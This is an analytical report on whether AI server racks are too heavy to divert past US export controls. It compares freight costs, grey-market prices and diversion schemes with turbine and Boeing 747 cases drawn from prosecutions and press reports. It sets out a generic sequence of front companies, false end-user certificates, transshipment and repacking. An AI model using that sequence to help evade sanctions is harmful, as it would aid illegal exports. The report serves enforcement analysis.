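# How bulky high-value hardware is diverted: AI server racks compared with aircraft, gas turbines and industrial machinery

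## The claim that AI racks are too heavy and complex to divert

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, but some Chinese buyers have obtained them through diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a destination, user or use other than the one declared or licensed. Officials have dealt with the diversion of aircraft, gas turbines and machine tools for decades. The AI hardware at issue is mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, and the leading seller is the American company Nvidia. Nvidia's largest systems are full cabinets that weigh more than a tonne, need specialists to install them and come with support from their makers. Some people have argued that these properties protect the equipment from diversion.

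Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the best-known version of this argument in Taipei on 17 May 2025. Droulers (2025), in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*, quoted him as saying that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that "the Grace Blackwell system is nearly two tons", so nobody would be putting one in a pocket or a backpack. (Grace Blackwell combines Nvidia's Grace processors with its Blackwell GPUs.) *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence’*, from Tom's Hardware, gives a longer version, in which Huang also called the systems "fairly easy to keep track of" and said that customers police themselves because they want to keep buying. The article objects that smugglers already move stolen cars across borders.

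By December 2026 Huang's position had changed. Members of the House of Representatives questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reported that he admitted some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At a public hearing on 3 December, he told the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). He blamed "sources of leakages" in a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer companies that build them into machines for data centres and cloud firms. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Senator Elizabeth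 Warren accused him of lying in his earlier denials. According to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, he replied, "It was not a lie," and added that he believed one suspected customer, the Singapore firm Megaspeed, had not diverted chips.

In 2025 Huang denied that any AI chips were being diverted, but the reason he gave applies only to Nvidia's heaviest product. In 2026 he conceded that computers are being smuggled, without specifying in his answer to Scott what kind. If they were all small servers, his 2025 denial would be false, but his point about two-ton racks could still be right. The evidence therefore has to be sorted by the size of the machine.

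Besides weight, Nvidia has cited the hardware's sensitivity and data centres' need for service. In the spring of 2025 the AI developer Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in false baby bumps and packing them with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these as "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics", Fortune reported. That July the Financial Times reported that Nvidia chips worth at least $1 billion had reached China in three months. Nvidia responded that building data centres from smuggled products is "a losing proposition, both technically and economically". Data centres need service and support, it said, "which we provide only to authorized NVIDIA products" (Export Compliance Daily, *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year*, 2025).

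This claim is more careful than Huang's. It is that equipment can cross a border, but the buyer then gets poor value for the money. This seems somewhat plausible, since Nvidia lists three years of hardware and software support with its own eight-GPU server, and a smuggler's customer would not get that support. PC Gamer noted that the Financial Times found no evidence that Nvidia took part in the trade or knew of it.

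In March 2026 Warren and Senator Jim Banks asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled the officials who granted Nvidia licences to sell chips to China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

### Licences, end users and the Entity List

An export licence is government permission to send certain goods to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department issues licences for most goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the intended use and the end user (the person or organisation that will use the equipment), so the same server can be legal in one data centre and illegal in the one next door. The department also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive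 controlled goods without a licence.

Much of the difficulty in preventing diversion is that the buyer on the invoice may not be the end user. A front company buys goods in its own name for a hidden user. The goods may also be transshipped, or sent through a third country, to hide their destination.

Whether a shipment broke the law also depends on the rule in force on the day it left, and the rules change. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* reports that Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fit within the limits on sales to China, and that the government has since banned the chip and then lifted the ban. The Trump administration later allowed sales of the stronger H200 there too, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

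The weight of AI racks does not hinder remote use, because no equipment moves. Scott complained in his opening statement that Chinese developers use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the network (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### The hardware, from one GPU to a full rack

A person can carry a single data-centre GPU. It runs hot. Vultr, a cloud provider, says Nvidia's B200 draws up to 1,000 watts under load, and Tom's Hardware says the GPUs in the later GB300 systems draw up to 1,400 watts. Nvidia also supplies GPUs eight to a board, with switch chips that let every GPU exchange data directly with the others. The board cannot work alone, so a server maker mounts it in a chassis with ordinary processors, memory, drives and power supplies. The result is an eight-GPU server, a complete computer that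 a few people can lift with equipment.

Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications* list one of these servers at about 90 kg with H100 or H200 GPUs and 92 kg with B200s. Nvidia gives a maximum of 142.4 kg for its own B200 server, which has six 3.3-kilowatt power supplies. Its successor, with B300 GPUs, weighs 168 kg, or 207.6 kg packed, according to Nvidia, and ships in a box a little over a metre high and long.

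A rack-scale system is a full cabinet sold as one computer. Nvidia's version is the NVL72, which comes in two generations, GB200 and the newer GB300. According to the *Hardware* chapter of Nvidia's guide to the GB200 rack, the cabinet holds 18 compute trays with four GPUs and two processors each, nine switch trays that link all 72 GPUs, and shelves that convert incoming power to about 50 volts. Each compute tray runs its own operating system but takes its power and coolant from the rack. Lenovo lists the GB300 compute tray at 29 kg and the switch tray at 17 kg. The 27 trays weigh 675 kg in total, less than half the weight of the loaded cabinet.

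The server maker HPE lists the whole GB200 rack at 3,245 pounds with coolant (1.47 tonnes, or 1.6 American tons) and the GB300 at 3,300 pounds. TechRadar reported 1.36 tonnes for the model that Nvidia showed in 2024. Huang's "nearly two tons" was on the high side, though a shipping crate would account for some of the difference.

| Equipment | Specification from | GPUs | Weight | Weight per GPU |
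|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 server | Lenovo | 8 | 92 kg | 11.5 kg |
| DGX B200 server | Nvidia | 8 | 142 kg | 17.8 kg |
| DGX B300 server | Nvidia | 8 | 168 kg | 21.0 kg |
| GB300 compute tray | Lenovo | 4 | 29 kg | 7.3 kg |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | HPE | 72 | 1,472 kg | 20.4 kg |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | HPE | 72 | 1,497 kg | 20.8 kg |

A rack weighs about as much per GPU as Nvidia's own B300 server (last column), but all of the rack's weight comes in one piece.

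The rack also requires far more of the building. HPE gives a nominal draw of 132 kilowatts for both generations, roughly the average consumption of a hundred American homes, and advises data centres to provide for peaks of 192 kilowatts. In Lenovo's version, liquid removes about 90% of the heat and air removes the rest. The coolant passes through cold plates on the chips and then to a distribution unit, which transfers the heat to the building's water loop through a heat exchanger. One of the units HPE sells can serve eight racks. A site without a cooling tower or water supply could still cool a rack, because Supermicro (2025), another server maker, offers units that discharge the heat to air. These have capacities of 180 and 240 kilowatts, either of which is enough for one rack at its nominal load.

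Press reports often call an eight-GPU server a "rack". Engadget's account of the Financial Times investigation mentions smuggled "ready-built racks", which could describe either a 100 kg server in a metal frame or a 1.5-tonne NVL72. Conversely, Tom's Hardware used "servers" for full racks when it paraphrased Huang as saying that they weigh several tons. The number of GPUs is a more reliable guide to which hardware a report means than either word.

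### Three barriers as testable claims

The weight claim is that a rack-scale system is too heavy to reach a barred buyer without unusual difficulty or without somebody noticing. Evidence against it would include equally heavy equipment reaching barred users by ordinary freight, freight bills that are tiny compared with the price of the goods, and racks being shipped as separate trays, so that nobody has to move 1.5 tonnes at once. Evidence for it would include seizures that began with a suspicious crate, or smugglers choosing servers when they could get both servers and racks.

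The installation claim is that nobody can get the equipment working without its maker. "Maker" could mean Nvidia, which designs the rack, or companies such as HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, which build and sell versions of it. If it means Nvidia, documents from Nvidia and these companies are evidence against the claim. Supermicro's *SuperServer srs-gb200-nvl72* advertises on-site installation by Supermicro, and HPE sells installation as one of many optional services. Lenovo assembles and tests its water-cooled racks at the factory so that they can go straight into use at the customer's site. Even for its own B200 server, Nvidia specifies only "technically qualified persons" on its *Safety* page.

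These documents don't rule out a weaker version of the claim. The work may need scarce specialists, who might refuse a suspicious job or report it, and the hard part may be commissioning, the tests and adjustments that bring installed equipment into working order. A diverted system that ran properly after outsiders installed it would be evidence against this version.

The service claim is that a diverted system without its maker's continuing support soon stops, or yields too little to justify its price. Whether the yield is too low, making the system "a losing proposition", depends on the buyer's alternatives. Suppose that a data centre without support loses a fifth of its working hours, so each useful hour costs 25% more. That is a bad bargain for a buyer who could have bought legally, but it may be tolerable for one who had no legal option. The strongest evidence against the claim would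 be diverted systems running for a long time on grey-market servicing, meaning repair, spare parts or software support from outside the maker's authorised network. Diverted machines sitting idle for lack of parts would support it.

The specification sheets suggest that a shortage of spare trays is a likelier obstacle to repair than a shortage of Nvidia engineers, at least for routine faults. HPE designs some parts for customers to replace themselves, and charges for travel and labour if they ask HPE to do it. Nvidia says the rack's modular design makes servicing easier. Lenovo advises buyers who want next-day repair to keep spare trays on site, equal to about 2% of their order.

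The argument that AI racks are too heavy and complex to divert succeeds if any one of the barriers holds. A counterexample must therefore overcome all of them, and few machines are documented that far. A server that crossed a border but stayed in its box is evidence only about transport. Diverted aircraft, turbines and machine tools are useful comparisons because some have a longer documented history, but they are evidence about heavy equipment that depends on its maker, not about AI racks in particular. A turbine may need to run for decades to recover its purchase price and a GPU for only a few years, so poor servicing may not affect both equally.

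### How far to trust each kind of record

A conviction after trial is the strongest record, because a judge or jury has heard the defence and found every element of the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt. A guilty plea is nearly as strong, because the defendant admits the facts in it, but the two sides negotiate the wording, and prosecutors may drop conduct they could have charged. Settlements with an agency need closer reading, because some contain admissions, while in others the company pays a penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

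An indictment is an accusation, issued after a grand jury has heard only the prosecution's evidence and found probable cause. Indictments are often the most detailed documents available, with quoted messages and invoices, but their claims have not yet been tested at trial. The Justice Department's March 2026 charges against three men tied to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), including a co-founder, were untested accusations of this kind when Reuters reported them.

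The Financial Times based its July 2025 investigation on sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals, but Reuters could not independently verify it, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. The investigation is good evidence that a trade existed and weaker evidence of its size. Huang's testimony has since strengthened the evidence that it existed. He was under oath and speaking against his company's interest, so his acknowledgement is more credible than the earlier denials, although he stated it as a belief and gave no details.

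Court records are much better evidence on transport than on installation and service. A court trying an export case has to decide whether the defendant knowingly sent, or conspired to send, goods without a licence. It doesn't have to decide whether the goods arrived or whether anyone got them to work, so the record may not cover the engineering even when the defendant is convicted.

Known cases also over-represent schemes that were caught, and the distortion may differ between racks and servers. In a hypothetical example, smugglers move 100 consignments of servers and 10 of racks, and investigators catch 10% of the server consignments but 50% of the rack consignments because racks are conspicuous. Racks would then make up five of the 15 known cases, or a third, but only one eleventh of the trade. If rack buyers are instead better funded and use real data centres abroad as cover, investigators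 may catch a smaller share of them, and the record will understate racks. The delay before cases reach court also makes the record understate racks. HPE issued its first specification sheet for the GB200 rack in May 2025, and export prosecutions can take years, so the court files of 2026 would contain few racks even if many had been smuggled.

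## What weight adds to the cost of moving equipment

There may be few racks in the court files, but a rack's freight bill is easy to estimate without them. Carriers charge a rate per kilogram, so the bill is that rate times the weight of the packed goods. Dividing by the price of the goods gives freight's share of the price:

*freight share = (rate per kg × weight) ÷ price = rate per kg ÷ value density*

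A machine's freight share depends on its value density, which is its price divided by its weight. A machine ten times as heavy and ten times as expensive as another has the same freight share.

### Four machines compared

One reported grey-market price for an NVL72 is about 40 million yuan, or about $5.6 million at 7.15 yuan to the dollar. That exchange rate is implied by Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*, which summarises the Financial Times investigation of July 2025. The price is plausible, though an asking price doesn't prove that anyone delivered a rack. Nine eight-GPU servers, which also hold 72 GPUs in total, would have cost $4.4 million at the prices the newspaper found.

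HPE lists the GB200 rack at 1,472 kg without its crate. Packaging adds 24% to the weight of Nvidia's B300 server, and the same proportion would bring the rack to about 1,820 kg, close to Huang's figure.

The Financial Times reports prices of up to about $489,000 for an eight-GPU B200 server. The retailer Wiredzone lists a Supermicro model at 133 kg, or 155 kg packed.

Prosecutors in Hamburg valued the four Siemens gas turbines that ended up in Crimea at 111 million euros, according to ARC (2024), a Ukrainian association that follows the occupation of the peninsula. That is nearly 28 million euros each, or about $30 million at the exchange rate of the time. The 200-tonne weight in the table is a round assumption for a turbine of this class. The machine tool is a hypothetical large machining centre that weighs 20 tonnes packed and costs $1 million.

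Freight rates vary by route and season, so the table assumes round figures of $1 per kilogram for slow surface transport and $10 per kilogram for expensive air freight.

| Equipment | Price | Packed weight | Value density | Freight share at $1/kg | Freight share at $10/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 rack | $5.6 million | 1,820 kg | $3,080/kg | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Eight-GPU B200 server | $489,000 | 155 kg | $3,150/kg | 0.03% | 0.3% |
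| Siemens SGT5-2000E turbine | $30 million | 200,000 kg (assumed) | $150/kg | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Large machine tool (hypothetical) | $1 million | 20,000 kg | $50/kg | 2% | 20% |

The rack and the server are worth almost the same per kilogram, so a smuggler who chose the lighter one would save almost nothing on freight per dollar of hardware. Both are worth about 20 times as much per kilogram as the turbine. A carrier would have to charge more than $300 per kilogram for freight to reach a tenth of the rack's price.

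These results don't depend much on the assumptions. A rate per kilogram leaves out some costs of moving heavy goods, such as hiring a crane or riggers, but adding $50,000 for these would only raise the rack's share from 0.3% to 1.2%. The turbine figure is the least certain, because a single 200-tonne piece needs special ships and cranes and could cost far more per kilogram than ordinary sea freight.

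Air carriers also charge for volume when goods are bulky, typically counting every 6,000 cubic centimetres as at least one kilogram. AI hardware is too dense for this to matter. A GB200 rack from GIGABYTE, another server maker, measures 1,068 by 600 by 2,299 mm, according to its data sheet. By volume it would count as about 246 kg, a sixth of its actual weight.

### The grey-market premium

Besides freight, the costs of evading export controls include front companies, brokers, lost shipments and what people charge for risking prison. Nobody publishes accounts of these costs, but the difference between the Chinese and American prices roughly indicates their total.

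In July 2025 the Financial Times found B200 servers selling in China for 3 to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% above American prices, according to Notebookcheck. A server that sold for $489,000 would have cost about $326,000 in the United States, leaving a dealer who bought it at that price $163,000 for the costs of evasion and profit. Air freight at $10 per kilogram would have cost $1,550, about 1% of that margin.

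The premium understates the buyer's disadvantage, because the buyer also goes without Nvidia's support and may risk American sanctions. Notebookcheck reports that leading Chinese technology companies stayed out of the market because of their compliance programmes, leaving smaller firms, independent data-centre operators and organisations already on US blacklists as buyers. The premium overstates the sellers' costs whenever goods are scarce, because sellers can then charge more than evasion costs them.

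Later prices suggest that scarcity is the larger problem. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), reporting for Reuters, obtained prices for B300 servers from industry sources in April 2026. *倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300"), from the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), followed the trade in Shenzhen until October. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the highest price.

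| Date | Server | Price in China | Price in the US | Premium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | up to $489,000 | about $326,000 (implied) | 50% | Notebookcheck |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan ($586,000) | $500,000 | 17% | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million yuan ($1.02 million) | $550,000 | 86% | Pan and colleagues |
| October 2026 | B300 | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | $550,000 | over 360% | 财经杂志 |
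| November 2026 | B300 | up to $3.4 million | $570,000–680,000 (implied) | 400–500% | Ferreira |

(The dollar figures for late 2025 and April 2026 use the 6.83 yuan per dollar that Reuters gave in April. Those for October use Caijing's rate of about 6.7.)

By October, the price of a B300 server in China had more than quadrupled since late 2025. The server's weight had not changed, and neither freight nor anything else about the hardware can explain the increase.

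Pan and colleagues' sources blamed a crackdown on smuggling and said the shortage followed the March prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder. Demand was also strong, because Chinese firms needed computing power to run their AI models. Chinese customs had also restricted supply by freezing imports of legally approved chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The price of servers with the five-year-old A100 roughly tripled in about the same period, to as much as 600,000 yuan, which points to a general shortage rather than a new difficulty in moving the latest machines.

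Supply can also lower the premium. In mid-May 2025 a B200 server cost more than 4 million yuan. By July the price had fallen and resellers reported less trade in B200s, as customers considered the H20, which Nvidia could legally sell in China again.

In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese firms' remote use of AI chips in other countries. Sellers then offered thousands of B300s, which two people told CNBC had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). The hourly rent for a B300 in the United States fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, while rents in China rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese article that draws on the South China Morning Post.

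The low premiums are therefore a better guide to evasion costs than the high ones. If dealers were willing to supply B300s in late 2025 at 17% above the American price, their costs beyond that price can't have been much more than $86,000 per server. But a small error in either price would change that figure a lot, and it is unclear whether the Chinese price included tax. Caijing gives the value-added tax on ordinary imports from Hong Kong as 13%. If the 4 million yuan price included it, only about $18,000 would be left for everything else, which seems too little. Some dealers may have bought below the usual American price, or sold without paying the tax.

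The autumn 2026 prices are less reliable because they are asking prices in a market with very little stock. One middleman in the Caijing article, Zhou Zijie, went to a Shenzhen hotel where the owner of some B300s was said to be staying. He found 40 or 50 people waiting outside, and everyone he asked was another middleman. After two months he had not closed a deal. 方 reports that by December resellers in Shenzhen were saying the B300 was out of stock.

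Rental income is another reason for doubt. In April, a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month. At that rent, a server bought for 7 million yuan would earn back its price in about three years, before electricity and other running costs, while one bought for 17 million yuan would take seven and a half. A buyer who paid 17 million yuan must have expected rents to rise a great deal, or needed the server for something other than renting it out.

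Brokers take part of the premium, though individual fees can be small. Zhou asked for about 33,500 yuan per server, well under 1% of the price. But a chain may include several brokers, partly because each extra layer shields the people behind it. 财经杂志 found that the large profits went to transit companies outside China.

Buyers also risk the seller defaulting. In one example from the article, a seller agrees to deliver a server for 7 million yuan, and by the time it arrives the market price has passed 13 million. The seller can break the contract, pay a 30% penalty, sell to somebody else and still make 3 to 4 million yuan more than by honoring the contract. Zhou believed that all the servers available for immediate sale had come from such broken contracts.

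### Lifting, vehicles and witnesses

Weight rules out some ways of moving hardware. A traveller can hide a GPU in a suitcase, but not a server that weighs 155 kg in its box. A couple of people with a pallet truck can still load a server into a van. The Financial Times found that Chinese distributors let buyers test the hardware on site and then collect it in person.

A crated rack needs a forklift, a lorry and a floor that can bear the load. It is also 2.3 metres tall. The cargo holds of passenger aircraft are only about 1.6 metres high, so an upright rack has to fly on a freighter. Nvidia's B300 server comes in a box just over a metre high and could go on either. The rack is slightly too tall for the door of a standard shipping container, but it fits through the door of the common "high-cube" type. A 200-tonne turbine is much harder to move, because only some ports have cranes that can lift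 it and few roads can carry it.

Each extra piece of equipment brings more people into contact with the goods, but they don't all have to know what they are handling. Another middleman in the Caijing article, Zhang Yilin, said he arranged the transport of two B300 servers from Japan to China in March and April 2026. He expected to make about 10,000 yuan. A friend had told him the servers cost 60,000 to 70,000 yuan each, but he later looked them up and found that the pair was worth more than 10 million yuan. This is only his account, and he has a conviction for smuggling leopard cubs, but the story doesn't flatter him. If the man arranging the transport didn't know what the servers were worth, a forklift driver moving a sealed crate is unlikely to know either.

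Weight also puts more money into each shipment. Suppose that officials seize one shipment in ten, whatever its size. A buyer who orders a single rack then has a 10% chance of losing everything. A buyer who orders nine servers in nine separate shipments will probably lose at least one, but has less than a 1% chance of losing more than three. The expected loss is 10% in both cases, but a small firm might survive losing a server or two and not survive losing $5.6 million at once. (This assumes that the seizures are independent. If one seized server leads investigators to the others, splitting the order helps less.)

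By the same reasoning, the weight claim could still be right if being large and unusual makes a rack more likely to attract attention. Air freight for a rack costs about 0.3% of its price, so one additional seizure in every 300 shipments would cost a smuggler about as much as the freight for all 300. Even a slight increase in attention would therefore matter more than the cost of carrying the rack.

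A crated rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes, as much as a large car, so it doesn't stand out at a port that loads cars by the thousand. A standard 40-foot container can carry more than 25 tonnes. Freight companies move such loads every day for any customer with plausible papers. They ask for a description of the goods, their value and a consignee, but they don't normally visit the consignee's data centre.

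Zhang's next deal ran into difficulties over tax and payment, not over moving the machines. In September 2026 he went with a buyer to three warehouses in Hong Kong, where he counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100s and more than ten H200s. The buyer wanted four servers with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. Those chips are also under US export controls. The two sides argued over who should pay the import tax, and then Zhang's group could not get the foreign currency to the seller. A mainland trading company took over the payment, the customs declaration and the transport, and Zhang earned nothing.

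The turbines were more than a hundred times as heavy as a crated rack, but they also travelled as ordinary commercial cargo. They went by sea from Hamburg to St Petersburg between November 2015 and January 2016, according to the prosecutors' account in ARC. Their declared destination was Taman, in southern Russia, where the sanctions on Crimea did not apply.

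## False buyers and routes through third countries

Nobody had to hide the Siemens turbines when they left Hamburg, because their papers named a permitted destination. Other diversion cases, involving another turbine, several Boeing 747s and thousands of AI chips, worked in much the same way. The equipment travelled openly, and the main lie was about who would use it. The sequence usually runs like this:

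1. A buyer with a plausible reason to own the equipment places an order.
2. The seller checks the buyer and makes a sale that looks lawful.
3. A freight company carries the goods to a permitted country, or just to a warehouse in the seller's own country.
4. Somebody changes the papers, the labels or the packaging.
5. The goods make a second journey, to the hidden user.

Some schemes skip a step or change the order.

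### How the sequence works and where it fails

The buyer is often a front company, which can cost very little to set up. In a case in Tampa, Florida, prosecutors allege that the firm Janford Realtor served as the buyer of GPUs bound for China. The firm had never completed a real-estate deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A dealer near Houston gave vacant office suites as business addresses, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025).

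The size of the order matters much more at this step than the weight of the goods. A firm needs only a plausible name to buy one server, but to buy hundreds it has to look like a business with a data centre, customers and revenue.

Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, are accused of trying to buy servers through Thailand. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, they used a Thai company's name in October 2023 to order 750 servers for about $170 million from a hardware firm in California. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order. Then, with a compliance review coming up, he asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to the email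 thread. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" for the thread to include nobody from the Thai company. The chip maker could not verify the Thai end user, and the sale fell through. In April, English tried to order 500 servers using a second Thai company, but that attempt also failed.

When prosecutors announced the charges, which are still unproven, in March 2026, they quoted text messages that suggest the men put a lot of work into their story. When Kelly passed on a request for details of the company's customers and revenue, English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." Kelly later drafted a message to recruit partners that mentioned customers in China. Zheng told him to take China out and added that nobody could use their conversations as evidence.

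If the prosecutors' account is right, office staff read an email thread, asked about the customer, and stopped an order for 750 servers before any left a warehouse. Their grounds for suspicion did not depend on the servers' weight.

Sellers of controlled goods often ask for an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods and where. A buyer who lies on the certificate can be prosecuted, but some may lie anyway. Makers of heavy equipment may be better able to check, because turbines and rack-scale systems are more expensive than GPUs and sell in far smaller numbers. The makers can investigate each buyer, or even visit. This advantage shrinks when they sell through a dealer.

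If a seller accepts a false buyer and the shipping papers are false only about the user, a customs officer who opens the crate will find exactly what the papers list. An inspection can catch a traveller hiding GPUs in a suitcase, but it won't expose this kind of diversion, even though a bigger crate is easier to notice. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which the labels gave Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Shipments to those countries didn't need a licence at the time, and the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left the United States. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States.

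A new invoice, label or owner then breaks the link between the original sale and the next shipment. In the Supermicro case, for example, prosecutors allege that some of the equipment went on to China in unmarked boxes. Repacking a rack takes more labour than repacking a server, but it needs only a warehouse, a forklift and a few workers, any of whom could report the scheme.

The second journey starts in the third country, where customs officers enforce local law and may have no reason to stop goods that anyone there can legally own. The original seller normally doesn't see this shipment. The scheme can still fail if a local official asks where the goods are going, or if someone later asks to see equipment that has already left.

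Payment moves in the opposite direction, from the hidden user through the front company to the seller, and splitting a shipment into smaller boxes doesn't reduce the amount transferred. In the Tampa case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators received over $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, according to the Justice Department's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested exporting artificial intelligence technology*.

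### A turbine for a Russian oil platform

The Vectra 40G is a power turbine made by the American company Dresser-Rand. Hot gas from a separate engine turns its shaft, which drives a compressor or generator. Three people went to prison over a failed attempt to send one to the Russian Arctic.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States restricted exports of equipment for Russian deep-water and Arctic offshore oil projects. In 2016 a company controlled by the Russian government accepted a proposal from Oleg Nikitin, the head of KS Engineering in St Petersburg, to supply an American turbine for about $17.3 million, according to the Justice Department's *Owner of Russian energy company sentenced to federal prison*. The law firm Willkie summarised the indictment in Willkie's *Five individuals and three companies charged with attempted sanctions evasions* (2019). The turbine was for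 a generator on the Prirazlomnaya oil platform, and the company that was to receive it was on the Entity List. (Prosecutors called the platform a deep-water one. It actually stands in shallow water, but the restrictions covered Arctic offshore projects too.)

Nikitin did not approach Dresser-Rand himself. He conspired with Gabriele Villone, the owner of GVA International Oil and Gas Services in Italy. Villone then hired Dali Bagrou, whose company, World Mining and Oil Supply, was in Dacula, Georgia, to obtain the turbine from the manufacturer and ship it overseas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Italian company admits guilt in scheme* (2021) sets out these roles. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.)

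A sale from one American company to another needs no export licence, so an American buyer was useful to the group. It gave the manufacturer and the government documents stating that a company in or near Atlanta would use the turbine. According to the indictment, the defendants also claimed that the turbine was for a sugar factory in Russia. The Barents Observer's *New tech to Russia’s Arctic oil platform stirs scandal in U.S* cites a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the shipment was addressed to Kazakhstan. The group may have used all three versions at different stages, since a manufacturer, an exporter and a foreign customs office ask different questions, but the public reports don't explain how the versions were related.

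Kommersant put the turbine's cost at $6.5 million. If that is right, the Russian customer had agreed to pay about 2.7 times as much. The $10.8 million difference may not all have been profit, because the contract may have covered other equipment or services and several intermediaries had to share the money. But the difference is far too large to be explained by freight. Even at $10 per kilogram, it would pay for moving 1,080 tonnes, more than the weight of five of the turbines that went to Crimea.

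According to Kommersant, customs officials in Europe became suspicious about the delivery and sent the turbine back to the United States, where American authorities began their own investigation. The Moscow Times' *$6.5M U.S. Tech Bound for Russia Seized by Authorities* carried the same story but relied on Kommersant, so it is not independent confirmation. Prosecutors did not mention a stop in Europe in their press releases.

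In 2019 agents arrested Nikitin, Villone and Bagrou in Savannah, a port in Georgia, while they were trying to complete the deal. Kommersant reported five arrests, probably counting everyone who had been charged. The other two defendants, Anton Cheremukhin of KS Engineering and Bruno Caparini of GVA, were still wanted in November 2021.

All three people arrested pleaded guilty. Nikitin and Villone each received 28 months in prison, and the judge fined Nikitin $5,000. Bagrou received 51 months. He also agreed to forfeit a house worth about $800,000 that he had bought with money from the scheme, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia company and owner sentenced for role in scheme* (2021). The three companies each received five years' probation.

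None of these accounts connects the failure with the turbine's size. If Kommersant is right, the turbine had already crossed the Atlantic when officials stopped it, so its bulk had not kept it in the United States. Kommersant reports that the delivery made officials suspicious, but does not say what was wrong with it. Officials may have looked more closely at a large crate than they would have at a small one. Or they may have wondered who in Kazakhstan needed such a specialised turbine, in which case its rarity raised suspicion, not its weight. The case gives the weight claim no real support, but the record is too thin to rule out that size contributed to the failure.

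### Boeing 747s for Mahan Air

An aircraft can fly to its hidden user, so it doesn't need a freight company. Balli Aviation, a British company, supplied three Boeing 747s to the Iranian airline Mahan Air by separating who owned the aircraft from who used them.

American officials alleged that three subsidiaries of the British group Balli (Blue Sky One, Blue Sky Two and Blue Sky Three) each acquired a 747 and exported it indirectly to Iran in about February 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Balli Aviation Ltd. and Balli Group PLC* values the three aircraft at about $142 million. In a statement included in FlightSource's *Balli Aviation Responds to Settlement with U.S. Authorities* (2010), Balli said it had leased the aircraft without crews to Blue Airways, a company registered in Armenia, which had made them available to Mahan.

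The Blue Sky companies bought the aircraft with financing from an Iranian airline, according to the Justice Department's *U.K. Firm Fined $2 Million After Pleading Guilty*. The bureau alleged that the money came from Iran's Foreign Exchange Reserve Fund and that Balli concealed this from the US government.

A 747 that flies scheduled routes is hard to hide. Starting in about July 2007, the manufacturer and the US government warned Balli that the aircraft were flying in and out of Iran under Iranian flight numbers. The bureau alleged that Balli ignored the warnings and, from October, conspired with the airline to keep the aircraft in use. In March 2008 the bureau temporarily barred Balli from dealing in American exports, but by the bureau's account the conspiracy continued until at least that October.

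The manufacturer knew who was flying these aircraft and where, but the scheme allegedly went on for another 15 months. An AI rack would be harder to follow because it has no flight number and can't be seen once it is inside a building, although Huang said that Nvidia's heavy systems are "fairly easy to keep track of".

Early warning did not bring the first three aircraft back promptly, but it was of some use with a second group. The bureau alleged that Balli had also tried to supply three more 747s, worth about $135 million, and had continued to negotiate over them in the summer of 2008, in breach of the temporary order. Balli said these aircraft never entered service.

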